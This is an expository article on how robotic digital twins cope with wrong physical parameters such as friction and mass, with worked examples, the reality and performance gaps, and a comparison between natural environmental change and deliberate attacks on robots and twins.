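# Robustness of robotic digital twins to changes in physical conditions, and how it differs from robustness to attack

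## What is a robotic digital twin, and what would make one robust?

A robotic digital twin is a simulation of one particular robot and its surroundings. Data from the robot keep it up to date, and people or software use it to make decisions about the robot. The simulation needs values for physical quantities such as the friction of a table top or the mass of a box. If the table gets wet or the box gets heavier, those values are wrong, and predictions based on them may be wrong too. These errors can make the robot fail at its task, or they can have no effect on the outcome.

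*Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of digital twinning to NASA in the 1960s and to the simulations that helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home. It dates the formal concept to a talk on product lifecycle management that Michael Grieves gave at the University of Michigan in 2002. According to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), the name came around 2010 from technology planning at NASA that John Vickers co-led. NASA had spacecraft in mind, but the Academies define a digital twin more broadly, as a virtual construct that imitates a system, takes updates from it, predicts its behaviour and informs decisions. Their definition also covers twins of tumours, farms and cities. Several experts told the Academies' committee that no agreed definition exists.

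The most popular way to distinguish digital twins from other digital representations is by the direction in which data flow automatically. This classification goes back to *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018), and *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfeiffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it. A digital model, such as a computer-aided design of a car, has no automated data flow between the object and the software. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the object to the software, as in a dashboard display that tracks a car's speed and mileage. In a digital twin, data also flow back automatically, so a change in the software changes the machine. When Kritzinger and colleagues classified the manufacturing literature this way, they found many models and shadows but few twins. The National Academies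 are less strict about the return flow and allow a person to read the twin's output and decide what the machine should do.

Much robotics research uses "digital twin" even more loosely, for any simulation that matches a real scene. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) defines digital twins as "strict replicas of the geometry and object layouts" of a scene, and its system builds one from a single video. The system gets each object's mass and friction by querying a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, so these values are educated guesses from appearance. *TwinBridge* (2026) likewise describes reconstructed twins as places to train robots. By the data-flow test, many of these are digital models. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes a simulation that sends commands to a real arm sorting microscope slides but reads the slides' positions from a prepared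 spreadsheet, so nothing comes back from the real scene. Whatever it is called, a simulation that receives no data from the robot cannot correct itself.

### One arm, four uses

People use twins to plan a robot's motions, to train it, to test it before it moves, and to monitor it while it works. One robot arm at Queen's University Belfast has a twin that is used for all four. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026), the arm, a small commercial model called the xArm5, had to reach a cube on a table without touching the boxes in between.

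The twin runs in a simulator, a program that takes the current state of the robot and its surroundings, plus an action, and computes the next state. The arm chooses its actions by a policy, written π, which is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. In reinforcement learning, the program learns this rule by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward (here for reaching the cube while keeping a safe distance from a small obstacle), and adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. Training on the real arm would be slow and would break things, so it happens in the twin, which moves the cube and the obstacle to new places at every attempt.

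Once the policy works, the virtual arm runs one attempt ahead of the real one. Each preview takes one or two seconds and produces a planned motion. The joint commands go to the real arm only if the virtual arm reached the cube without a collision. A depth camera over the table monitors the scene and gives the twin the positions of objects. If somebody puts a larger box in the way and the virtual arm hits it, the real arm waits. An operator then demonstrates a way round the box in virtual reality, training resumes in the updated scene, and the new policy has to pass the same test.

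The camera supplies the kind, position and height of each object, but not friction or mass. If someone waxed the table or filled a box with sand, the twin would look the same. This hardly matters for an arm that is supposed to avoid the boxes, but it might matter a great deal if the arm has to push them.

Friction and mass are environment parameters, physical quantities that the simulation needs as numbers, written together as θ. The value the twin assumes is the nominal value. The National Academies distinguish parameters from states, the quantities a simulation solves for as it runs, such as the position and speed of a box. They add that the distinction is not always clear, because many twins are built for situations in which the parameters keep changing and have to be estimated repeatedly.

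### Three things "robust" can mean

Suppose the arm now has to push a box to a mark, and overnight the table becomes more slippery than the twin assumes. An engineer who wants a robust twin could mean quite different things by "robust".

One is that the twin's predictions stay accurate on the slippery table. This is demanding, because the simulator must contain the right physics, and its parameters must either cover the new conditions or change with them. Sun and colleagues point out that a twin calibrated only once, at design time, can become inaccurate when the environment changes, which is when an autonomous robot most needs it.

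Or the engineer may not care about the predictions so long as the box arrives. Robustness is then a property of the decisions, meaning that the plan or policy developed with the twin still works even though the twin is wrong. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to bring objects to set goals. Without retraining, it succeeded in 76% of attempts on a real Panda arm. The failures may not all come from physics, because the policy relied on a second program that worked out the object's position from camera images, and real images differ from simulated ones. Whether 76% counts as robust depends on what the user needs, and a success rate does not show how long the arm took or how close it came to failing.

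In the remaining sense, a twin is robust if the system detects and corrects its errors. *Digital Twin in Safety-Critical Robotics Applications* (Baidya, Das and colleagues, 2022) implements only the detection, for a Franka arm. The program sends the same waypoints to the real and virtual arms, compares where they end up, and alerts the user and records the data when the difference exceeds a set threshold. The user has to find the cause. The Belfast arm goes further by updating the scene from its camera and retraining its policy, but only for changes the camera can see.

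A system can have any one of these properties without the others, so calling a twin "robust" is ambiguous unless the property is specified. A policy may work on every table in a building even though the twin it came from describes none of them correctly. An accurate twin can still yield a plan with so little margin that a millimetre of error makes it fail. A twin that corrects itself is still wrong until it detects the error.

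### The reality gap and the performance gap

The difference between accurate predictions and working decisions has a standard mathematical form. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of how robots move from simulation to the real world, separate two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its main parts are a gap in sensing and a gap in dynamics, and the dynamics part is

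$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here *s* is a state and *a* is an action. $T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the simulator's probability distribution over what happens next, and $T_{\text{real}}$ is the true distribution. *D* measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over states and actions that occur in the real world. A wrong θ affects this average by changing $T_{\text{sim}}$.

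The performance gap concerns one given policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\big|.$$

*J* is the policy's expected return, meaning the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

The table could also be less slippery than the twin assumes, with a true friction coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.3. If a robot strikes the box so that it leaves at 1 metre per second, the twin predicts that it will slide about 17 centimetres, but the real box stops after about 10. Another robot keeps its gripper behind the box and pushes until the camera shows the box at the mark. This robot succeeds on either surface if its motors are strong enough. Both robots use the same inaccurate twin, but the striking robot has a large performance gap and the pushing robot has almost none, because the pushing robot tracks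 the box as it moves and corrects for the twin's error.

Feedback of this kind probably explains a result in *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025). One policy was trained in a conventional simulator and another in a neural network that had learned to imitate that simulator, and each then moved a real Franka arm to 50 target positions. The average final error was 4.6 millimetres for the first policy and 1.9 for the second. Both policies acted through a controller that drives each joint towards a commanded position, which compensates for many small errors in the simulated physics. The test was also easy, because the arm moved through free air without touching any object.

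An error can also be harmless because it has no bearing on the task. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, imagine a room with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static does badly on any comparison of distributions, yet it gives every policy exactly its true value. Errors in situations the policy never encounters are harmless for the same reason. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which engineers who tuned a simulator's physical parameters for good control did better than those who used the most likely values, so a wrong friction coefficient can even be better for planning than the right one. They conclude that replicating real dynamics exactly is neither achievable in practice nor required.

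None of this makes the reality gap safe to ignore. A result called the simulation lemma puts a ceiling on how far a policy's value can differ between two environments. In the classic form that *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) sets out to improve, if the rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

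where ε is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this comes to 49.5, on a scale where the best possible return is 100. So an error of one per cent at each step could in principle cost half of everything. The classic bound overstates the danger somewhat, because it lets the same probability go astray afresh at every step, and the paper derives a tighter one. But the lemma sets no lower limit, and a large error may still cost nothing.

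The most important thing about a model's errors is where they occur. As Dann and colleagues note, a model that is right 99% of the time on average can still be wrong about one crucial transition, and a training program that searches for high reward may well find that transition and produce a policy that depends on it. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) gives an example in which a learned model of a legged robot's dynamics predicts stable walking for a policy that fails catastrophically in the simulator the model was supposed to reproduce.

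The performance gap measures disagreement between simulation and reality, so a policy that fails equally in both has a gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of transfer as making $G_{\text{perf}}$ small, but a robot that never moves could meet that aim if it is read literally. A useful robot also needs a high $J_{\text{real}}$.

### Ice and attackers

Neither formula has a term for why the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones. Baidya and colleagues mention two causes, changes in the environment and anomalies introduced by an adversary. Both may produce the same result in a twin that only compares positions against a threshold, but only an adversary can tailor the change to the robot's policy. Ice on a floor is equally slippery whatever policy the robot runs. An attacker may know the policy and can look for the patch of floor, the payload or the false sensor reading that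 makes it fail. If a policy fails at one friction value in ten thousand, the weather will seldom produce that value, but an attacker has to find it only once. In the notation above, environmental variation changes θ independently of π, while an adversary can choose θ as a function of π.

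## Why does a wrong value for friction or mass make a twin fail?

A wrong value of θ can ruin a plan even if no attacker chose it. How much harm it does depends on how the parameter affects the outcome. The outcome may be off by roughly as much as the parameter, or a modest error may flip a yes-or-no result. Errors too small to notice can also add up during a long motion. A program that searches the twin for the best plan tends to find plans that look good because the twin is wrong.

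In the examples below, the twin assumes a friction coefficient μ of 0.60, but the true value is 0.42, 30% lower. The coefficient is the ratio of the maximum friction force to the force pressing the surfaces together.

### Errors in proportion

A wheeled robot that brakes as hard as its grip allows stops in a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where *v* is its speed and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. From 2 metres per second, the twin predicts a stop in 0.34 metres, but the real robot needs 0.49. The error grows with the square of the speed, so at 4 metres per second the robot overshoots by 58 centimetres instead of 15. Mass does not appear in the formula. A heavier robot is harder to stop, but it also presses harder on the floor and gains friction in the same proportion, so a wrong mass does no harm here as long as the brakes are strong enough.

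Mass matters a great deal for an arm. Suppose the gripper holds a 1-kilogram object half a metre from a joint, and the object's mass is missing from the twin. The object's weight exerts a torque of about 4.9 newton-metres on the joint. If the joint gives way like a spring with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, it turns by 0.049 radians and the object hangs 2.5 centimetres too low. That error would keep the arm from sliding the object into a slot, but would hardly matter if the arm were dropping it into a bin.

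Engineers can deal with proportional errors by leaving a margin. If they know that friction may fall by 30%, they can plan for stopping distances 43% longer than the twin predicts.

### Thresholds

A margin is harder to choose when the outcome changes abruptly. A block on a slope stays put as long as the coefficient of friction, μ, is at least the tangent of the slope's angle, which is 0.47 for a 25° slope. On that slope, the block stays put if μ is 0.60 and slides if it is 0.42. If friction stays the same once the block is moving, it travels about 20 centimetres in the first second and 80 in the first two. On a 20° slope, using one of these friction values in place of the other would have no effect, because the block would stay put at either. The size of a parameter error is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows how close the system is to a threshold.

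Robots meet such thresholds whenever a grasp might slip or a foot might slide, and standard measures of accuracy can miss them. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a planner's model had noise in a quantity that decided which goal was active. The planner succeeded in 197 of 240 attempts, ended in a hazard in 35, and ran out of time in 8. The outcome depended on whether the noise flipped the planner's belief at a few decision points, and the model's total prediction error captured none of this variation.

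NASA's InSight lander met a threshold of this kind on Mars. It carried a 40-centimetre probe, the "mole", that had to hammer itself three to five metres into the soil to measure the heat flowing out of the planet. *The InSight-HP3 Mole on Mars* (Spohn, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) explains that each stroke also produced a recoil, and friction between the soil and the hull had to supply about 5.4 newtons to balance it. The designers expected loose sand, which would press against the hull and provide that friction. Instead, the mole landed on a crust of soil that stuck together, perhaps 20 centimetres thick, and photographs showed it standing in a pit with nearly vertical walls. Soil that holds together this well barely presses on the hull, so it provides little friction.

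Tests on Earth had suggested that the mole would reach 70 centimetres after a few hundred strokes. On Mars, it had not reached that depth after 3,881 strokes, and after almost two years of rescue attempts its tip was only about 37 centimetres down. The soil also resisted penetration more than expected, so friction was not the only problem. The mole had met its formal requirements, but these specified its performance in two test sands that did not resemble the crust. The engineers used a container of sand to represent Mars, but a digital twin with the same assumptions about the soil would presumably have misled them in the same way.

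### Accumulation

A wrong value for friction or mass tends to push every error in the same direction, so the errors add up. Suppose a robot moves a box across a table in 100 short pushes without checking where the box is. If friction is slightly higher than the twin assumes and each push leaves the box 1 millimetre short, the box ends up 10 centimetres short. If the errors were random and independent, with a typical size of 1 millimetre and no preferred direction, most of them would cancel. The typical total would be only 1 centimetre, because it grows with the square root of the number of errors.

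In *A Dual Digital Twin Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Laukaitis, Šareiko and Mažeika (2025) give an example with two widely used simulators, MuJoCo and Webots. In each, they sent the same constant wheel speed to a model of the four-wheeled Pioneer 3-AT robot. After three seconds, the robot had travelled 0.92 metres in MuJoCo and 0.84 metres in Webots. If the difference kept growing at that rate, it would exceed 1.5 metres within a minute.

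Errors can compound over repeated contacts. When a ball bounces, it keeps a fraction of its speed called the coefficient of restitution. If the twin assumes 0.80 and the true value is 0.75, the ball's first bounce is 12% lower than predicted and its fifth is 48% lower. Unstable systems amplify errors too. Laukaitis and colleagues also simulated a pole standing on a cart and let it fall from a tilt of 0.001 radians. The difference between simulators would be hard to see in the first few steps, but the pole reached 1 radian after 1.52 seconds in Webots and 2.06 seconds in MuJoCo.

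A model can therefore predict single steps well and still predict a long motion poorly. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that one-step predictions may look accurate on average while longer simulated runs distort the estimated value of a policy. Feedback prevents this build-up. If the robot looks at the box after every push, only the millimetre of error from the last push remains.

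### Selection

Planning and training both try many candidates in the twin and keep the one that scores best. Each score is the candidate's true value plus an error, so a candidate can score best because it is good or because the twin overrates it. Suppose 100 plans are equally good in reality, and the twin's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The top score will then exceed that plan's true value by about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.5 for 10 plans and 3.2 for 1,000. The chosen plan nearly always does worse in reality than in the twin, even though the twin isn't biased towards any particular plan.

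*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for autonomous driving, identifies this as the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. If all the plans really are equally good, the curse costs nothing except a false expectation. The robot loses out when an overrated plan beats a better one. Let *e* be the twin's error for a plan (its score in the twin minus its true value), let $\hat p$ be the plan that scores best in the twin, and let $p^*$ be the plan that is best in reality. The twin scored $\hat p$ at least as high as $p^*$, so

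$$0 \le J_{\text{real}}(p^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat p) \le e(\hat p) - e(p^*).$$

The loss depends only on the errors for these two plans, so accuracy on the others does not reduce it. *SAFER* notes that the search tends to favour plans that the model overrates, typically ones that its data do not cover.

If the friction value in a twin is too high, the twin overrates every plan that relies on grip. These shared errors can do more harm than independent ones. For example, a robot may have to reach a shelf as quickly as possible and stop in front of it. The quickest plan in the twin brakes at the last moment, 34 centimetres from the shelf. On the real floor, which is more slippery, the robot hits the shelf at about 1.1 metres per second. A plan that began braking 20 centimetres earlier would have worked, but it scored lower because it was slower.

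*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) defines a "simulation optimization bias" for robot training. Suppose engineers draw the simulator's parameters at random from the right distribution and train the best policy for that draw. The bias is the average score of such policies in their own simulators, minus the best average score any one policy could achieve across the whole distribution. The paper shows that this bias is never negative. Even unbiased errors in the parameters produce optimistic results, because the policy adapts to the errors in its simulator.

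They also trained policies for two balancing machines using only the manufacturer's parameter values. One machine tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Training on nominal values can therefore fail badly, but these trials don't show how much of the failure came from selection and how much from the ordinary difficulty of balancing something with the wrong parameter values.

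*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a careful choice of model could avoid the problem. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that, when the set of policies is large enough, a model's ranking either matches the real one exactly or reverses at least one pair. The proof excludes cases in which every policy scores the same. A twin with a wrong friction value will seldom get the whole ranking right, so some reversal is close to inevitable. But the theorem does not show that the reversal is large or that a search will find it. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a program can plan while keeping reversals within a chosen tolerance.

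More powerful search does not necessarily make a planner exploit its model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on simulated navigation tasks and found no evidence that combining the model's gradients with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. All the planners predicted higher scores than they achieved, and by nearly the same amount. The gap was between 2.05 and 2.19 points at the shortest planning horizon, and rose slightly to between 2.41 and 2.56 when the horizon was three times as long. The paper attributes this overestimation to the way the value estimates were trained.

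### Wrong values and wrong equations

In all the worked examples, the twin has the right equations, and correcting a number would fix it. Other errors lie in the equations themselves. Aljalbout and colleagues list the usual simplifications. Most simulators treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, although real links bend and real joints have play. To save computing time, they also model contact at points instead of over areas and replace the complicated behaviour of friction with a simple rule. A twin that treats a sponge as a rigid block has no parameter for how far the sponge squashes, so measuring its mass and friction more carefully will not correct this error.

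The friction inside a robot's joints shows the difference. Viscous friction is proportional to speed, so it vanishes when the joint is still. Static friction holds a still joint in place until the motor overcomes it. Suppose a joint resists with 2 newton-metres at any speed, and an engineer models this as viscous friction, with a coefficient that gives the right value at 1 radian per second. At 0.1 radians per second, the model predicts 0.2 newton-metres, a tenth of the true value. A coefficient that is right at this lower speed would make the prediction ten times too high at 1 radian per second.

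In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report this problem with a 32-kilogram six-legged robot. They trained its policy in simulations that varied the motors' inertia, viscous friction and control settings but left out static friction, which no range of values for those parameters could have replaced. The real robot could walk only backward and fell when moving forward. After they replaced the joint equations with a neural network trained on recordings of the backward walking, the robot walked stably on flat ground but could not manage stairs. It performed well on both only after they added static friction to the simulation.

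Fitting a simulator to real data can expose the same kind of error. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) tuned the contact parameters of three simulators to match recordings of a cube tossed onto a table. The simulators reproduced impacts without rebound surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bouncing, even with parameters chosen for that cube.

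Often both kinds of error are present, and an experiment with a pole balanced on a cart gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. Laukaitis and colleagues trained a balancing policy in MuJoCo, where it earned an average reward of 991.9 over ten attempts. In Webots the same policy earned 561.4. After comparing the two simulators' behaviour, they increased the joint damping by 75% and reduced friction by 20%. The reward in Webots rose to 869.7, which recovered about 72% of the loss. They attribute most of the remainder to differences in how the two simulators handle contact and advance the equations through time, which no friction value would change. The split is approximate, since other values might have recovered more. The experiment also had no physical robot, so one simulator stood in for one.

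A fitted value can hide an error in the equations. The engineer with the viscous joint has a model that works at one speed, and may conclude that the coefficient is correct. The error appears only at another speed. A twin can therefore match its robot on the day of calibration and go wrong later, even though the robot's physical properties have not changed.

### What changes in service

But physical properties change, and at very different rates. Wear loosens gears and alters the texture of surfaces over months. Temperature affects motors, sensors and batteries within a shift. A battery's voltage falls as it runs down, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that this lowers the maximum torque a motor can deliver. Simulators rarely include this loss, which depends on the battery's load, temperature and age. A robot's payload changes as soon as it picks something up, which alters its total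 mass and centre of mass. Dust or water can change a floor's grip in minutes.

On 16 March 2019, rain made a haul road slippery at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. An empty driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to the company's report, which the state's director of mine safety relayed in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. The trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 kilometres per hour, and nobody was hurt. BHP had not restricted the fleet's speed because the rain came so suddenly. Slowing down would have helped, since stopping distance depends on the square of speed. After a 30% loss of friction, a truck that drives 16% slower can stop in the same distance as before. A twin that assumed a dry road would have the same weakness as the operating rules in this accident, which did not involve a twin.

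*A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (Narayanan, Ajith and colleagues, 2026) describes two factory trials of a robot that sews denim shorts. In the first, the team used an open-loop sewing strategy that it had validated with digital twins and in the laboratory. The robot followed its planned path without using sensors to correct it. In the factory, changes in humidity altered the fabric even within a single production lot. Pieces curled and lost their shape, which interfered with grasping and sewing. For the second trial, the team added cameras that located and aligned each piece and corrected the robot's path as it sewed.

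This twin was a digital model under the data-flow test because it received no live data during production. Its purpose was to check reach, clearance, the order of operations and timing. It probably had no parameter that a humidity reading could have corrected. If so, the error was in the model's form rather than in a parameter's value. The original strategy still succeeded in 90% of 70 attempts at sewing back pockets, and the improved system succeeded in 90% of 50 attempts at the harder three-dimensional seams. Narayanan and colleagues have not yet broken down the failures by cause, so it is unclear how many humidity caused.

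## How does a change in the environment differ from an attack?

Unlike ice or wear, an attacker can tailor a disturbance to the robot's policy. Attackers can also choose when to act, falsify the data instead of altering the floor, and try something else if the first attempt fails. Engineers therefore have to specify robustness to attack differently from robustness to natural changes.

### Dependence on the policy

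A wheeled robot taking a bend with a radius *r* of 1 metre at a speed *v* of 2 metres per second needs a tyre friction coefficient of at least $v^2/(rg)$, or 0.41, to hold the curve. Oil with a coefficient of 0.15 makes it slide in the bend but hardly matters on a straight stretch at constant speed. If the bend takes up 2 metres of a 100-metre route, a small leak at a random spot lands there about 2% of the time, while a saboteur who knows the route can put the oil there every time. If the robot slows to 1 metre per second in the bend, it needs a coefficient of only 0.10 and the oil does not make it slide, so the saboteur would look for another spot, perhaps where the robot brakes.

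Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, compared random and deliberately chosen pushes to the body of a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walking on flat ground. The pushes were limited to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four kinds of standard push test caused no falls in 1,000 trials. They then trained an adversary, a second program that observed the robot's state and was penalized for as long as the robot stayed up. Under the same force limit, the adversary made the robot fall every time.

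The absence of falls in 1,000 trials suggests that random pushes of these kinds cause a fall less than about 0.3% of the time, but the trials did not measure how often deliberately chosen pushes would cause one. The adversary also had the advantage of being able to change its push at every control step, while the standard tests used constant, brief or slowly changing pushes.

### Timing

Wear and sensor noise affect a robot throughout its work, including the many moments when it can easily cope with them. An attacker can time a disturbance for a moment when the robot is unable to cope. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained an adversary to do this to a simulated humanoid. The adversary could alter both the policy's observations and its actions, but training penalized it for every step at which it intervened,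 so it had to find the few steps where intervening mattered.

Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, points out that a four-legged robot has less support whenever a leg is in the air, which happens in every stride, and that anyone watching can see the rhythm of its steps. A communication delay of 50 milliseconds, which would have no noticeable effect on a wheeled robot, can make it miss a step on a staircase and fall.

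An attack differs from a natural change in that it tends to come when the robot is vulnerable. Natural changes can also be sudden, as when rain starts or a robot picks up a load.

### Ways into a twin

A slippery floor changes how the robot moves, and the sensors record that motion with some noise. An attacker can also falsify the record. In the earlier braking example, the real robot needed 0.49 metres to stop. If the twin estimates friction from stopping distance, it would correctly calculate a coefficient of 0.42. If an attacker changes the recorded distance to 0.34 metres, the twin calculates 0.60 and plans for a floor with far more grip than the real one. Updating normally brings a twin closer to reality, but updating it with falsified distances keeps it wrong.

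False measurements can also originate in a robot's physical surroundings. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis of robots that take instructions through language models, covers misleading signs and altered terrain that make a robot detect a safe path where there is none.

An attacker can also alter commands. Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn that someone who controls a twin could operate the machine remotely while the display shows the operator nothing unusual. Sabouri describes a real weakness of this type in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. According to a security notice from October 2025, its control channel lacked encryption and authentication, so an attacker on the robot's network could pose as the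 operator.

An attacker may also tamper with the model itself. Voas and colleagues note that twins can share definitions, the files that describe a type of object, so one corrupted file may affect several twins. *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Udeshi, Raz and colleagues, 2026) mentions controller software with hidden faults that appear only when the machine reaches a particular state, so tests that never reach that state would miss them. Rewards can also be corrupted. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does damage during training, because a finished policy no longer uses rewards.

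An attacker can benefit from access to a twin without changing anything. *A Survey on Privacy Attacks Against Digital Twin Systems in AI-Robotics* (Fernandez, Neupane and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could query a twin enough times to train a substitute on its outputs. With a good copy, the attacker can search for weaknesses without going near the robot.

Sensors and data links also fail by accident. Cameras get dirty, messages arrive late, and a reading can stick at one value. A fault in the data therefore does not prove an attack, though accidents rarely produce a false reading and a false display that agree with each other.

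### Response to defences

A change in the environment does not adapt to the robot's defences, but an attacker may well switch to whatever the defender left unprotected. Shi and colleagues showed this by first letting an adversary push a robot sideways in only one direction and retraining the robot to withstand it. They then trained a new adversary that could push both ways, and it made the robot fall mainly by pushing in the other direction. However, when they retrained a stronger policy against a wider mix of disturbances, a new adversary with the same limits failed to make the robot fall.

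An attacker who can do research is especially hard to predict. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker with two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Each would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. An attacker who knew only these odds would probably choose B, so the defender should spend everything on stopping B. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it will not, and the attacker then switches to A. In that case, concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while a weaker defence against both plans saves 576,000. An attacker with a copy of a robot's twin could do this sort of research easily.

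In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found a similar contrast when they studied how to divide a limited budget among several sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate spending on the sites where protection does the most good, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. For example, if rain is the only worry, a warehouse with a wet loading dock and a dry, rarely used ramp should put its anti-slip mats on the dock. If the worry is sabotage, the ramp needs mats too, because a saboteur could easily target it if it were left bare.

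The attacker's ability to respond can also help the defender. Brown and Cox point out that visible defences may deter an attacker but not a natural hazard.

### Operating ranges and threat models

An operating range for a warehouse robot might state that friction lies between 0.35 and 0.70 on 99.9% of working days and that no load exceeds 5 kilograms. Engineers can check these figures against records, and Voas and colleagues recommend storing the tolerances and expected uses with the twin. The percentage means little against an attacker, who can wait for the one day in a thousand when friction falls outside the range. Brown and Cox argue that an attacker who waits for good conditions succeeds more often, so nobody can calculate the risk without knowing how long the attacker is prepared to wait.

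A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they can access and how much they can change. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) gives a clear example for a twin that tracks people walking through a city. The attacker can falsify the readings of up to a fixed number of sensors, but each false reading must be a plausible count. The attacker cannot alter the twin's parameters or the physical world, so a defence designed for this threat model is not guaranteed to work if someone blocks a street.

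A threat model should also specify the attacker's skill. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make their simulated robot fall, using joysticks to push it and override some of its commands. Each had five minutes, and only three succeeded. A trained adversary, slowed down to make the comparison fairer, made the robot fall in 1.38 seconds on average. A policy that withstands human volunteers may still fail against someone who can train an adversary on a copy of the simulation.

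Evidence that a robot is robust to changes in its environment does not show that it is robust to attack, or the reverse. ANYmal has certificates for use in explosive atmospheres, but Sabouri warns against reading them as evidence that it can resist a cyberattack. Much research on attacks limits them to small changes, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that natural variation in data takes forms these limits do not capture. For example, a policy that withstands any 2% change in friction, however an attacker times it, may still fail in rain that lowers friction by 30%.

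### Borderline cases

Someone who greases a floor to make a robot fall is an attacker, even if they know nothing about robots. But if they pour the grease at random, the floor is no harder for the robot to handle than one made slippery by a leaking machine. The motive matters more afterwards, because a saboteur may come back, whereas the leak stops once the machine is repaired.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study a case of this type in a cooking game. An attacker changes the kitchen only before play starts, by leaving a few onions or dishes on the counters or putting onions in a pot. The attacker uses knowledge of the policy to choose the items and their places, which greatly reduces the policy's reward. Ordinary play could leave the same items in the same places, but would seldom produce such a harmful arrangement.

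People can also react to a robot without meaning any harm. If pedestrians learn that a delivery robot always stops for them, more of them will step in front of it, and its journeys will take longer than the twin predicts. Their behaviour changes when the robot's policy changes, as an attacker's would, but they only want to cross and are not looking for ways to make the robot fail.

Wear may also depend on the policy. A robot that brakes hard wears down its tyres and loses the grip that hard braking requires. Treating natural changes as independent of the policy is therefore only an approximation, which is good for weather but poor for tyre wear.

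A change in the environment can, by chance, seem as well timed as an attack. Suppose a walkway sways 1.9 times a second under a robot that takes 2 steps a second. The sway drifts in and out of time with the steps every ten seconds, so it will regularly push the robot at its least stable moment. If the robot changes its pace, the walkway will probably keep swaying as before, whereas an attacker would adjust to the new pace.

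The size of a disturbance may not distinguish an attack from a natural change either. Shi and colleagues made a real ANYmal lose its balance by falsifying its commands and its sense of which way was up, with errors of no more than 3 degrees. During an ordinary indoor walk, the robot's own estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees. They conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal use is not negligible. In their simulations, however, neither kind of falsification was enough alone to cause a failure, and natural errors would have to follow a harmful sequence by chance. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) addresses the separate problem of working out the cause afterwards from the data.

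### Should engineers treat nature as an adversary?

Engineers often plan for the worst case even when they expect no attacker, as if someone had chosen the friction to make the robot fail. They do this mainly because they have no probabilities they trust. When a robot is going to a new building, for example, they have no record of that building's floors. When it is uncertain what an attacker knows, Brown and Cox likewise recommend listing the possibilities that fit the evidence and minimizing the largest expected loss.

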